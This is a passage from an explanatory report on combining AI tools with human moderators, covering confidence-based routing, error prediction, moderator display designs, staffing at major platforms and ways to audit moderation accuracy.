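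A delegation rule turns one person's conditional reliance into a policy for the whole team. In the earlier queue of 800 English and 200 Amharic posts, the rule "the tool decides English posts, and an Amharic speaker decides Amharic posts" would match the moderator's best result, but she would read 200 posts instead of 1,000. Her colleagues can also see, debate and test the rule, which they can't do with an unwritten habit. The rule applies however confident the tool is, so an Amharic speaker would still decide an Amharic post that the tool gets wrong with 99% confidence.

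The same approach works for communities. In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-4o could predict which comments Reddit's moderators had removed. On a scale from 0 to 100, it scored 75 in a debating community and 33 in one about anime. A platform might let such a model act in the first community but not in the second, whereas a global threshold would treat them alike.

People have to update written rules as slang changes, though. The experiment by Lai and colleagues doesn't show how much abuse such rules miss, because nobody in it acted on comments the rules didn't cover.

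### Predicting when a language model is wrong

Language models can give several signs that an answer is doubtful, and a platform can train a second, smaller model to combine them. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, did this with three kinds of signal:

- the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers, for example how far the top answer was ahead of the next
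- the confidence the model stated when asked
- whether the model chose one of two extra answers, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition"

The second model learns from labelled examples to estimate the chance that the first model is right. The answer probabilities were generally the most useful signal. Leaving out stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5–15%. The "inconclusive" answers were rare, but a platform can use them to decide where to send a post. A post with too little evidence can go to a senior reviewer, and one that the policy doesn't cover can go to whoever writes the policy. Asking the model to reason in writing before it answered made it more confident without making its confidence more accurate, so Bachar and colleagues left that step out.

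On an English text dataset, the combined signals separated right answers from wrong ones better than any single measure for all seven models tested. The AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.93 for GPT-4o mini, but only from 0.905 to 0.906 for the stronger GPT-4o. The method helped less reliably on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, where context failures are most likely. The AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.89 for GPT-4o mini but fell from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

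Bachar and colleagues also estimated costs, assuming that a review costs 64% as much as an error. They report that for GPT-4o mini on the English texts, the combined signals cut the cost from $132 with the best simple measure to $38. This overstates the saving because their formula correctly assigns no cost to an error that a reviewer catches, but then also subtracts the cost of that error from the total. The table shows the costs without the extra subtraction, using counts derived from the published scores for about 900 labels, of which 150 were wrong.

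| Policy for GPT-4o mini | Labels sent to a person | Errors caught | Published cost | Recalculated cost (1 = one missed error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every label | 0 | 0 | $127 | 150 |
| Best simple measure | 331 | 117 | $132 | 245 |
| Combined signals | 148 | 105 | $38 | 140 |

The combined signals still do much better than the simple measure, because they catch nearly as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. But they save only about 7% compared with trusting every label. The cost rule explains why. If a review costs 64% as much as an error, escalating a label is worthwhile only when it is more than 64% likely to be wrong, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake. Of the labels escalated using the combined signals, 71% were wrong, compared with 35% for the simple measure.

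If a review costs only a tenth as much as an error, as in the $0.50 example, the three costs become 150, 66 and 60. Either kind of routing then saves more than half, and the choice between them matters far less. A platform should work out what its reviews and errors cost before it invests in a better predictor, which would also need labelled examples for every language it was used in.

### One day on Twitter

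The largest test of routing in moderation comes from Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They sampled 540,000 of the 375 million public tweets posted over 24 hours in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter. The sample covered eight languages and four countries where most people tweeted in English. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

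Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter had removed hateful tweets barely more often than neutral ones, but scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear and adult content was 17 points more likely. Tweets that called for violence were about as likely to disappear as other hateful tweets.

Tonneau and colleagues then tested whether open-source classifiers, Perspective or GPT-5.1 could have done the job alone. None had both high precision and high recall (the share of hateful tweets that a tool catches), so a platform that let any of them act alone would have to remove many harmless tweets or leave much of the hate online. Many false alarms were rude tweets that didn't attack a protected group, and others quoted or mentioned hate speech. The classifiers did especially badly in non-European languages.

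The best classifiers were much more useful for choosing what people should read. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. If 290 of 100,000 tweets were hateful, a moderator could find about 145 of them by reading the 3,200 with the highest scores. About one in 22 of the tweets she read would be hateful, compared with one in 345 if she read at random. Most would still break no hate speech rule, so the scores can't replace a reviewer.

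### How many moderators would it take?

Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which a classifier ranks tweets and moderators work down the list. To put the most visible hate first, they multiplied each tweet's hatefulness score by the logarithm of one plus its early engagement, meaning the likes, replies and shares it received in its first ten minutes. The number of tweets a team can review in a day is

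tweets reviewed = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day ÷ reviewers per tweet

With 100 tweets an hour, eight hours a day and three reviewers for each tweet, one moderator accounts for about 267 tweets a day.

The simulation used the moderator numbers that X (formerly Twitter) reported in 2023 for six of the languages, and assumed that 31% of the moderators' work concerned hate speech. With that staffing, the system prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets on average. Engagement fell meaningfully in English, French and German, but barely changed in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

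It took roughly 1,000 moderators to prevent most exposure to hate in German, and at least ten times as many to get a similar result in Arabic. This is partly because the classifier ranked Arabic hate less well, but there were also about nine times as many Arabic tweets, so volume may explain most of the difference. Either way, a platform that gives every language the same number of moderators will protect some users far better than others.

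Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets in all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderators and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. With one reviewer per tweet instead of three, it would take about 7,200 moderators and cost 2.6%. Ranking tweets by engagement keeps these figures down, because two thirds of hateful tweets got no engagement in their first ten minutes and about 11% drew 80% of the engagement. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that so much hate stays online because of how platforms spend their money, and that the technology is good enough to remove far more of it.

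That conclusion assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, because the simulation counts every hateful tweet that reaches a reviewer as removed. The AI's score determines which tweets people read but doesn't affect their decisions. If each of the three reviewers recognised 80% of hateful tweets, and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote would catch about 90%, and the 24.5% would fall to 22%. If all three missed the same tweets, the figure would fall to just under 20%.

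Wrongful removals could be a bigger problem, and the simulation doesn't count them. A moderator who knows that every tweet in her queue has a high hate score may defer to the classifier when she is unsure. Of the 3,200 top-ranked tweets in the example above, about 3,055 are not hateful. If the scores led reviewers to remove 10% of those, they would remove about 300 non-hateful tweets, roughly twice the number of hateful tweets in the queue. Reviewers could also start to ignore the scores, since people who see mostly false alarms tend to stop heeding them. The benefits of routing therefore depend on how well real reviewers handle the tool's advice.

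The simulation also credits moderators with preventing the likes and shares a tweet receives in its first ten minutes, even though the ranking depends on them to select tweets for review. Tonneau and colleagues treat early engagement as a stand-in for later exposure, so the 24.5% is best read as a rough guide to how much hate a team could reach in time.

### The posts that nobody reviews

Confidence routing leaves some posts unread by any person, and the tool's scores determine which ones. If half of hateful tweets are in the top 3.2% of scores, reviewers who read only that 3.2% will miss the other half. In the Korean test by Park and colleagues, most of the system's errors were on comments that no person had read.

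These errors also go unrecorded. If moderators review only the posts on which the tool is unsure, their reviews won't show how often it is wrong when it is confident. Engineers who retrain the tool on those reviews will have no corrections for its confident mistakes. Raising the confidence threshold from 80% to 90% doesn't help with a post that the tool misreads with 97% confidence.

A random sample can find such errors because it doesn't depend on the tool's confidence. Suppose the tool decides 100,000 posts by itself, and it is wrong on 40% of the 5,000 written in a certain dialect and 2% of the rest. If reviewers check 200 posts at random, they will find about eight errors, an error rate of 4%, which seems tolerable. About four of those errors will be among the roughly ten dialect posts in the sample, but a manager who looks only at the total won't notice.

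It is better to sample each language separately. For the same amount of work, reviewers could check 100 dialect posts and 100 others, and they would find about 40 errors in the first group and two in the second. They would then know the error rate in the dialect to within about 10 percentage points. Reviewers of the dialect posts have to speak the dialect, or they will miss many of the errors.

The platform can then use the measured error rate in the cost rule instead of the tool's stated confidence. If the tool labels a dialect post with 95% confidence, that figure implies an expected cost of $0.25. A review costs at least $0.50, so the rule would leave the post to the tool. But the sample shows that the true chance of error is about 40%, which raises the expected cost to $2.00. Escalating the post then reduces the expected cost only if the moderator is accurate enough on such posts. A moderator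 who speaks the dialect and is wrong on 15% of them brings it down to $1.25, but one who doesn't speak it and is wrong on 45% raises it to $2.75.

If there are too few such people to read every dialect post, they should review the posts where a review would prevent the most harm, such as those that many people are about to see or that might contain a threat. The tool will have to decide the rest, and the platform should keep checking a sample of them.

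Routing by language also depends on identifying the language correctly, which is hard when a dialect differs from the standard language in only a few words. The tool will therefore decide some dialect posts alone. When a moderator finds one in a random sample, the platform should record both the routing error and the error in the label.

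## What should the tool show the person who decides?

When a tool has low confidence about a case and the person can judge the evidence, the tool should show the evidence without its own answer. When several rules might apply, it can show arguments for and against each. An answer with a persuasive explanation helps people when the tool is right, but in recent experiments it misled them badly when the tool was wrong.

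Suppose a user reports a post that reads "We're going to bury them on Saturday". The writer is talking about a football match, but the tool classifies the post as a threat. The platform could choose from at least six options for what to show on the moderator's screen.

| Display | What the moderator sees | How it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Bare label | "Remove: threat" | Alerts her quickly to something she might have missed |
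| Label with confidence | "Remove: threat (71%)" | Tells her how much weight to give the label |
| Label with explanation | "Remove: threat. The writer announces violence against a group on a named day." | Lets her check the reasoning |
| Evidence only | The rest of the thread, and a fixture list with a local match on Saturday | Gives her facts and leaves the conclusion to her |
| Arguments for and against | "Threat: names a target and a day. Harmless: in sport, 'bury' means to beat heavily." | Makes her weigh more than one answer |
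| Required first judgement | Only the post, until she has chosen "keep" or "remove" | Gives her a view of her own before the label can influence it |

The last option is about the order in which things appear, so a platform can combine it with any of the others.

### Explanations that convince people either way

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a 2021 conference paper by Bansal and colleagues, explanations did not improve the joint decisions of people and AI, although designers had once hoped they would help people catch an AI's mistakes. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, cite the paper as an example of the "white-box paradox", in which an explanation makes wrong advice look reliable.

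An explanation helps someone spot errors only if it tends to look worse when the label is wrong. Suppose a tool is right on 80% of some kind of post, and a moderator has no view of her own. She finds the explanation convincing for 90% of the right labels and 80% of the wrong ones, because a language model can write a plausible defence of almost any label. After a convincing explanation, the chance that the label is right is

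(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.82

After an unconvincing explanation, it is still 0.67. She should follow the label in both cases, so reading the explanation took time without changing her decision.

Now suppose the explanation quotes the words in the thread that the label depends on, and she can check them. She finds only 30% of the explanations for wrong labels convincing. A convincing explanation now raises the chance that the label is right to 0.92. An unconvincing one lowers it to 0.36, which gives her good reason to overrule the label. An explanation should therefore point to something the reader can verify, such as the quoted phrase or the rule it breaks.

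### Confidence scores

In an experiment presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Fregosi and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from a simulated AI, and could then change it. The advice came with a phrase indicating high, moderate or slight confidence. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on half the puzzles, whereas people in a pilot study had solved about 26% alone.

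On eight puzzles, the stated confidence matched the correctness of the advice, meaning it was high when the advice was right or low when it was wrong. On seven it was mismatched, and on the remaining five it was medium. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the matched puzzles and by only 2 on the mismatched ones.

Fregosi and colleagues report people's reactions as ratios, which convert very roughly into RAIR and RSR.

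| Stated confidence | RAIR (good corrections accepted) | RSR (right answers kept against wrong advice) |
|---|---|---|
| High | About 0.6 | About 0.7 |
| Medium | About 0.4 | Over 0.9 |
| Low | Under 0.2 | Nearly 0.9 |

When the AI sounded sure, people accepted more of the corrections they needed, but they also dropped about three in ten of their right answers in favor of its confident mistakes. When it sounded unsure, they ignored most of its advice, including the good advice. They seem to have followed the stated confidence whether or not it was justified, and anyone who does that will benefit from confidence scores that match the AI's accuracy and be misled by scores that don't. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may also have affected the results.

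Participants rated confident advice as more useful than hesitant advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the confidence matched the correctness of the advice made much less difference to their ratings (2.21 against 2.09). A platform that chooses a tool by asking its moderators which one they find most useful could easily end up with the one that gives the most confident advice.

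Even if the scores are well calibrated, about five of every 100 labels shown at 95% confidence will be wrong, and the moderator can't tell from the score which ones.

The accuracy of a confidence score also depends on the sample behind it. In the earlier dialect example, the tool showed 95% confidence on posts where it was right 60% of the time. The screen should show the 60%, measured on recent posts in that dialect. Fregosi and colleagues preferred words to numbers because one earlier study had treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium. But a moderator who knows she is right on 85% of such posts needs a number, rather than a phrase like "moderately confident", to compare her accuracy with the tool's.

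Some researchers have argued for overstating a tool's confidence. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Vodrahalli and others in which this sometimes improved people's decisions. Overstating confidence might help a team that rejects too much good advice, but it would also make the tool's mistakes more persuasive, and moderators who discovered the exaggeration would have reason to ignore the scores.

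### Deciding before the label appears

A platform can hide the AI's label until the moderator has made a choice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) as evidence that requiring a first decision can reduce over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues call such devices cognitive forcing functions because they push people to think about a case before accepting the machine's answer.

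A moderator who decides before seeing the label can compare it with her own judgment, which gives her some protection if the label is wrong. However, Fregosi and colleagues' participants also decided first and still abandoned many right answers when the AI sounded sure. Deciding first can also lead her to reject a correct label, as Cabitza and colleagues' doctors did with most of the corrections they needed.

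Making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer changes how readily people switch to that answer, but it gives them no new information about which of the AI's labels are wrong. In the experiment about defendants that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, it didn't help people choose when to follow the AI.

It also takes time. If a moderator disagrees with the tool on 200 of 1,000 posts and looks again for 20 seconds each time, she spends an extra 67 minutes. Under a tight target, she may click anything to reveal the label, which defeats the purpose. A moderator who doesn't know the dialect can only guess, and may then defend her guess, so the first screen should include an "I don't know" button. But the platform also gets a record of first answers, which it can use to compute RAIR and RSR.

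### Nine displays for fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine displays on a task in which raters judged whether a sentence written by Google's chatbot was accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers counted as the right answer.

The researchers also trained an AI, based on the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro, to check the sentences. Given a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, for example, it splits the sentence into separate claims and searches the web. It picks out relevant quotations, such as how much vitamin C strawberries contain and how much an adult needs each day, then reasons from these to a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted results. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and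 the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online raters working without it were right on 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on 60.5% and the raters' majority on 71.3%. Sending those 280 to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

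By these figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on the 1,638 sentences it decided alone. Even if people had judged their 280 sentences perfectly, the combined system would have reached only 93.5% accuracy, because no display can help people correct mistakes on sentences they never see.

Jain and colleagues then showed nine groups of raters different parts of the AI's output, while a tenth group worked unaided. Each group had about 72 members, with no overlap. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for three of the groups. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

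| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict gained about 15 points of accuracy when the AI was right and lost slightly more when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the evidence gained 8 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters, perhaps because the AI had sometimes found good quotations but drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The evidence-only display was the only one that reliably raised accuracy over the whole set.

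The other groups help to show which parts of the output did the work:

- Search results without the selected quotations made no measurable difference, so the AI's choice of passages seems to have mattered.
- A verdict alone helped when it was right. It also lowered accuracy when it was wrong, but not by a statistically reliable amount.
- A verdict with a confidence score did reliable harm when it was wrong, cutting the odds of a right answer by about 30%. The difference from the bare verdict may be chance, but low scores clearly didn't stop people from following wrong verdicts, since the AI never claimed more than 62% on these sentences.
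- A "debate" display showed one full argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. It caused no over-reliance, but it didn't help when the AI was right either, and accuracy was 64.9%.

Raters may have ignored the debate. It had twice as much text as the next longest display, and Jain and colleagues hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides. Every display slowed people down, and search results alone slowed them the most.

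In a further round, 264 people rated sentences with the evidence display, which gave the researchers enough ratings to take majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences and brought the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. The system got about 38 more sentences right with these votes than with unaided raters.

### How much of the gain came from the evidence?

Practice may explain half or more of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The first figure came from people new to the task, and the second from a round open to everyone who had taken part before. When Jain and colleagues later retested the same pool, single unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Sending the 280 sentences to these practised raters without the display gave 90.3%, halfway between the two figures. Practice may have contributed more than that, because this round had fewer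 ratings per sentence, which makes majority votes less accurate.

In the same later round, the four options gave these results for the combined system:

| What practised raters saw | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer helped, and the fullest display lowered single raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The same display without the confidence score caused no statistically reliable drop. The paper gives the newcomers' majority accuracy as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another, so it's hard to say how much practice improved the majority votes.

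The threshold is a second weakness. Jain and colleagues chose 62% because it gave among the best results on the same sentences they used to measure the benefit. Choosing a threshold this way tends to overstate a method's benefit, and they name it as a key limitation. The result didn't depend much on the exact threshold, since a range of thresholds below 74% beat the AI alone. The later round kept 62% and beat the AI again with new ratings, but it reused the sentences and the AI's verdicts, so the threshold still needs a test on new sentences.

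The ten-group comparison is better evidence for the display because the groups were separate and worked over the same period. But it compared nine displays with one unaided group, and the overall benefit of evidence had a p-value of 0.023. If none of the displays had any effect, at least one of the nine would have a p-value that low by chance up to a fifth of the time.

Jain and colleagues also repeated part of the comparison with a bonus for accuracy. Raters with evidence were right on 72.4% of the 280 sentences and unaided raters on 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus didn't stop people who saw the full reasoning from following wrong verdicts, whereas money had reduced over-reliance in Vasconcelos's maze experiments. Evidence may therefore help raters most when they are new and have little incentive to search carefully themselves. It did no measurable harm in any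 round.

Moderators would need different evidence than fact-checkers do. A web page can settle how much vitamin C strawberries contain, but it may not settle whether a nickname is affectionate. A moderation tool could instead show the earlier messages in the thread, a note on local slang, or past rulings on similar posts. Park and colleagues' background notes for non-Korean moderators are one example.

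Evidence can still mislead by leaving out context. If a tool misclassifies the football post as a threat, it may pick out every violent word in the thread and omit the message that names the stadium. Jain and colleagues used a program to check that each quotation appeared word for word in the source, which rules out invented quotations but not one-sided selection. The moderator should therefore be able to open the whole thread.

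### Arguments for and against several answers

Jain and colleagues' raters in effect chose between "accurate" and "inaccurate", but a moderator often has to choose among many rules, and the tool may suggest one that is nearly right. In 2023 Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI" for choices like this. It gives evidence for and against several options without recommending one.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on people who report illegal posts. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users do this, and reports must give adequate reasons. Each of the 450 participants, all in Germany, went through an invented feed of 12 posts, two of which were illegal under German law. For each report, they picked a legal provision from a list modelled on Facebook's form, explained their choice and recommended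 an action.

A third of the participants worked unaided. Another third saw one suggested provision with a short justification. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. In both AI groups, the advice was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other. In the arguments display, wrong advice meant that the wrong provision had the strongest case.

| | One justified suggestion | Arguments for and against |
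|---|---|---|
| Chose the right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Chose the right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

An AI error lowered people's accuracy by 41 points with the single suggestion and by only 8 with the arguments. When the AI was right, people may have been slightly less accurate with the arguments, although the gap of about 5 points could be due to chance. The arguments also seem to have slowed people down by about half a minute, but the evidence is borderline.

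Plausible errors misled people most. For a post that calls refugees an infestation, the right provision is incitement to hatred. A tool might instead suggest incitement to crime (a near miss), insult (too broad) or forgery of data (irrelevant). The odds of choosing the right provision were about ten times as high after an irrelevant suggestion as after a near miss. The arguments display helped most with near misses and less with irrelevant suggestions, which people were already better at rejecting. This is encouraging for moderation, because a tool that misses context tends to make plausible mistakes, such as classifying a sporting boast as a threat.

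Sekwenz and colleagues report the unaided group's results for the written reasons but not for the choice of provision, so the study doesn't show whether arguments are better than no help. Accuracy in the arguments group depended little on whether the AI was right. People may have weighed the arguments well, or they may have skimmed them and decided for themselves, as Jain and colleagues' raters perhaps did with the debate.

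Each participant's two illegal posts were also versions of the same case. Someone who received correct advice on the first could reuse the provision on the second, which would make people using either display look better at resisting bad advice than they are.

Neither kind of help improved the written reasons. Two coders rated them on four five-point scales, and the three groups' averages differed by less than 0.2 points on each. The form already prompted everyone to mark the legal elements of the offence, which may have raised the quality of all the reports. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that a tool would have to help with the writing directly, for example by pointing out a missing element.

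The arguments didn't reduce severe recommendations such as removal or suspension either. When the AI suggested an overly broad provision, 91.7% of people shown the arguments recommended such an action, compared with 81.5% of those shown the single suggestion. This difference could be due to chance. Sekwenz and colleagues call this over-removal, but the posts were illegal, so removal may often have been the right response. The experiment can't show how the displays affect decisions about harmless posts, because the researchers excluded participants who reported any.

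### Which display suits which queue?

The best display depends on how often the tool is wrong on the posts that people see. If *e* is that error rate, then

accuracy with a display = (1 − *e*) × accuracy when the AI is right + *e* × accuracy when it is wrong

The table applies this to the results for new fact-checkers and for people reporting illegal posts. It assumes that the error rate doesn't affect how people react to right advice or to wrong advice, which is doubtful, since users may grow more careful when errors are common.

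| AI error rate | AI alone | Fact-checks: reasoning and verdict | Fact-checks: evidence only | Reports: one justified suggestion | Reports: arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 84% | 79% | 85% | 82% |
| 20% | 80% | 78% | 76% | 79% | 80% |
| 40% | 60% | 70% | 73% | 70% | 79% |

For the fact-checks, evidence alone becomes the better display once the AI is wrong on more than about 26% of cases. For the reports, arguments become better than the single suggestion at about 14%. Below those rates, the justified answer gives better results than the more cautious display, but the AI would nearly always do better if it decided alone. So if a platform can let its tool decide the posts that the tool judges well, it has little use for a justified label. The moderator will then see the posts on which the tool is often wrong, and for those she is better off with evidence, or with arguments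 when the tool tends to confuse neighbouring rules.

Some platforms can't divide the work this way, because the law or their own policy requires a person to approve every decision. A label can save time there without doing much harm if errors are rare. For spam, which a moderator can usually recognise at a glance, the label alone is enough. For harder posts, the platform should add the tool's measured accuracy on that kind of post and an explanation the moderator can check. It should hide the label for any language or topic where sampled error rates are high, even if the tool is accurate overall.

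Requiring the moderator to judge first makes most sense when she is likely to know more than the tool, as with posts in her own dialect. She reads the post and decides, then sees the tool's label, which prompts her to look again. If she is nearly always right when her decision and the label differ, the platform can drop the label for those posts so that she doesn't have to look twice.

None of the displays helps someone much if she can't understand the post, because she can't judge the evidence or arguments either. A button that passes the post to a colleague who knows the dialect will help her more.

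The right display may also change as moderators gain experience. In Jain and colleagues' study, practised raters did as well with no display as with one that showed evidence, and did worse with the fullest display. A platform can test whether its own moderators still benefit from the display by hiding it on a random share of their posts and comparing their accuracy with and without it.

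## How should a moderation team be staffed, trained and checked?

A moderation team needs reviewers who know the language and region of the posts they judge, and who have enough time to question the tool's labels. It also needs a second person to judge a random sample of posts without seeing the tool's label or the first reviewer's decision. The largest platforms have been moving work from people to AI, and they publish little about how well the remaining reviewers check the AI.

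### How large platforms divide the work

Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that newer AI systems would take over more of its moderation in the next few years and that it would rely less on outside contractors. AI will handle repetitive work, such as reviewing graphic content, and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as scams and drug sales. People will still make the riskiest decisions, including those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

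By June, language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, a summary of a Financial Times report. The company planned to replace more than 90% of them for some types of content by the end of the year.

In Meta's own tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that nobody outside the company has verified these results and that the accounts it consulted don't specify which languages the tests covered. This matters because an overall improvement can hide worse results in some languages. For example, if human reviewers make 900 mistakes in widely spoken languages and 100 in smaller ones, and the AI makes 720 and 150, the AI makes 13% fewer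 mistakes overall but 50% more in the smaller languages.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta employees complained of errors like these when they spoke anonymously to The Guardian in November 2026. They said that the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff. They also said that users now find it harder to reach anyone who can reverse a bad decision.

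Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The rate stayed about the same in the fourth quarter, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. A rate just below 0.1% would still mean nearly 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts. The rate also doesn't show what share of removals were wrong, because it is a share of all posts, most of which were never candidates for removal.

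TikTok reports more about its staff. According to Social Media Today, 3,738 people moderated TikTok's EU content in the first half of 2026, down from the 6,354 reported in October 2024. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in those six months, 94.1% of them without human review. Social Media Today quotes TikTok as saying that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the previous half-year were confirmed as correct. If that rate still held, TikTok's systems wrongly removed more than two million uploads in the first half of 2026. The rate doesn't cover violations that the systems left online.

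The evidence on YouTube comes mostly from outside researchers. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HateBuffer*, describe how YouTube sorts comments into "public", "held for review" and "likely spam", and leaves the ambiguous ones to people. *Trading nuance for scale?* analyses 439 million records of moderation decisions by YouTube and seven other very large platforms, taken from a public EU database where platforms must log each decision. It finds that the platforms enforced the vast majority of these decisions automatically and in the same way across Europe.

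Comparisons between platforms are rough at best. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the same database with the first reports that eight platforms filed on a common EU template. They found problems with consistency and completeness at all eight, and some platforms had put conflicting information in the reports and the database. The mix of content also affects comparisons. Most of TikTok's removals were automatic, but Park and colleagues note that people were involved in 99.75% of X's removals for hate speech in 2024.

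### Matching reviewers to language and region

A team can't check a tool in a language none of its members read. Kroet (2024), in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*, reported that TikTok had no moderators for Maltese or Irish, both official EU languages. The company had also cut its English, French and German moderators and added people with no assigned language.

Matching moderators to posts by language alone is imprecise. Capital's *TikTok a anunțat concedieri masive în echipele de moderare* reports that TikTok distributes posts to moderators by language, not region, so a Spanish speaker in Madrid might receive a joke from Guatemala. Shahid and colleagues' interviewees described the same problem with Swahili dialects. Lo's *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* reports that TikTok is also moving part of its safety staff into central hubs. A hub can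 employ people from many regions, but they may lose touch with local slang as they spend more time away.

A platform could record the dialects and communities each moderator knows, and test that knowledge with posts whose meaning a panel from the region has already settled. A moderator could also use her results to learn where her knowledge ends and when to pass a post on. For small languages, the platform may have to pay outside readers to check decisions, since a moderator who is the only Maltese speaker on staff, for example, would have no colleague able to check hers.

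### A second opinion that is really independent

In a blind second review, another moderator judges the same post and thread without seeing the tool's label or the first moderator's decision. If the second moderator saw the label, it could influence both moderators in the same way, and their agreement would prove little. The second moderator should also not know which posts are part of the check, because they might review those posts more carefully than usual.

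The posts have to be sampled at random, including from those on which the tool and moderator agreed, because mistakes they share never show up as disagreements. When the two reviewers differ, the first isn't necessarily wrong. If each is wrong on 10% of posts and their mistakes are unrelated, they will differ on 18%. A third person, ideally the one who knows the dialect best, has to settle those cases.

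The measured error rate also depends on the people who check. Meta reported that the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% after it improved reviewers' training and changed how they worked, which altered how they labelled the samples. When the error rate jumps, a manager can have the current checkers judge a fixed set of old posts again. If the verdicts differ from the earlier ones, the checkers probably account for at least part of the jump.

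Moderators then need to hear the results. In the earlier example, a 1% random sample of a moderator's work turned up only one wrong dialect label every five weeks. If the second reviewer draws five of his ten weekly posts from the dialect queue, he will find about two wrong labels a week. The feedback should include wrong labels the moderator accepted as well as right ones she rejected. It should group the cases by type, so she can see four misread greetings as a pattern. An accuracy score alone isn't enough, because a good record can lead people to trust a tool too much, as it did in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

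Error rates need the same breakdown by language, with the size of each sample beside them. Two errors in ten Amharic posts and 200 in 1,000 English ones both give a 20% error rate, but the first figure could easily be due to chance.

### What an override rate can and can't show

Atanassova, Khan and Khan (2026), in *When Should Your Team Override AI?*, propose a routine for teams that accept AI advice too readily or reject it too soon. It has five stages, which they call co-sensing, co-framing, co-deciding, action and feedback, and trust reconfiguration. They recommend tracking two figures:

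override rate = recommendations the team reversed ÷ all recommendations

override accuracy = correct reversals ÷ all reversals

The routine draws on earlier research, and its worked examples are a credit-scoring system and a customer service assistant. A moderator's low override rate is hard to interpret. Two moderators, Ana and Ben, use different tools, and each sees 1,000 labels.

| | Ana | Ben |
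|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels from the tool | 25 | 150 |
| Labels reversed | 20 | 20 |
| Correct reversals | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong labels left standing | 7 | 132 |
| Share of the tool's errors corrected | 72% | 12% |

Two moderators, Ana and Ben, both have an override rate of 2% and an override accuracy of 90%. Ana has a good tool and catches most of its mistakes, while Ben has a poor one and either rarely checks its labels or can't tell when they are wrong. The two figures don't show this difference because neither counts the wrong labels a moderator accepted.

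A blind second review reveals the difference between Ana and Ben. A colleague who rechecks 100 of the labels each moderator accepted will find about one mistake in Ana's sample and 13 in Ben's. The last row of the table is therefore the most useful of the three, although it also takes the most work to estimate.

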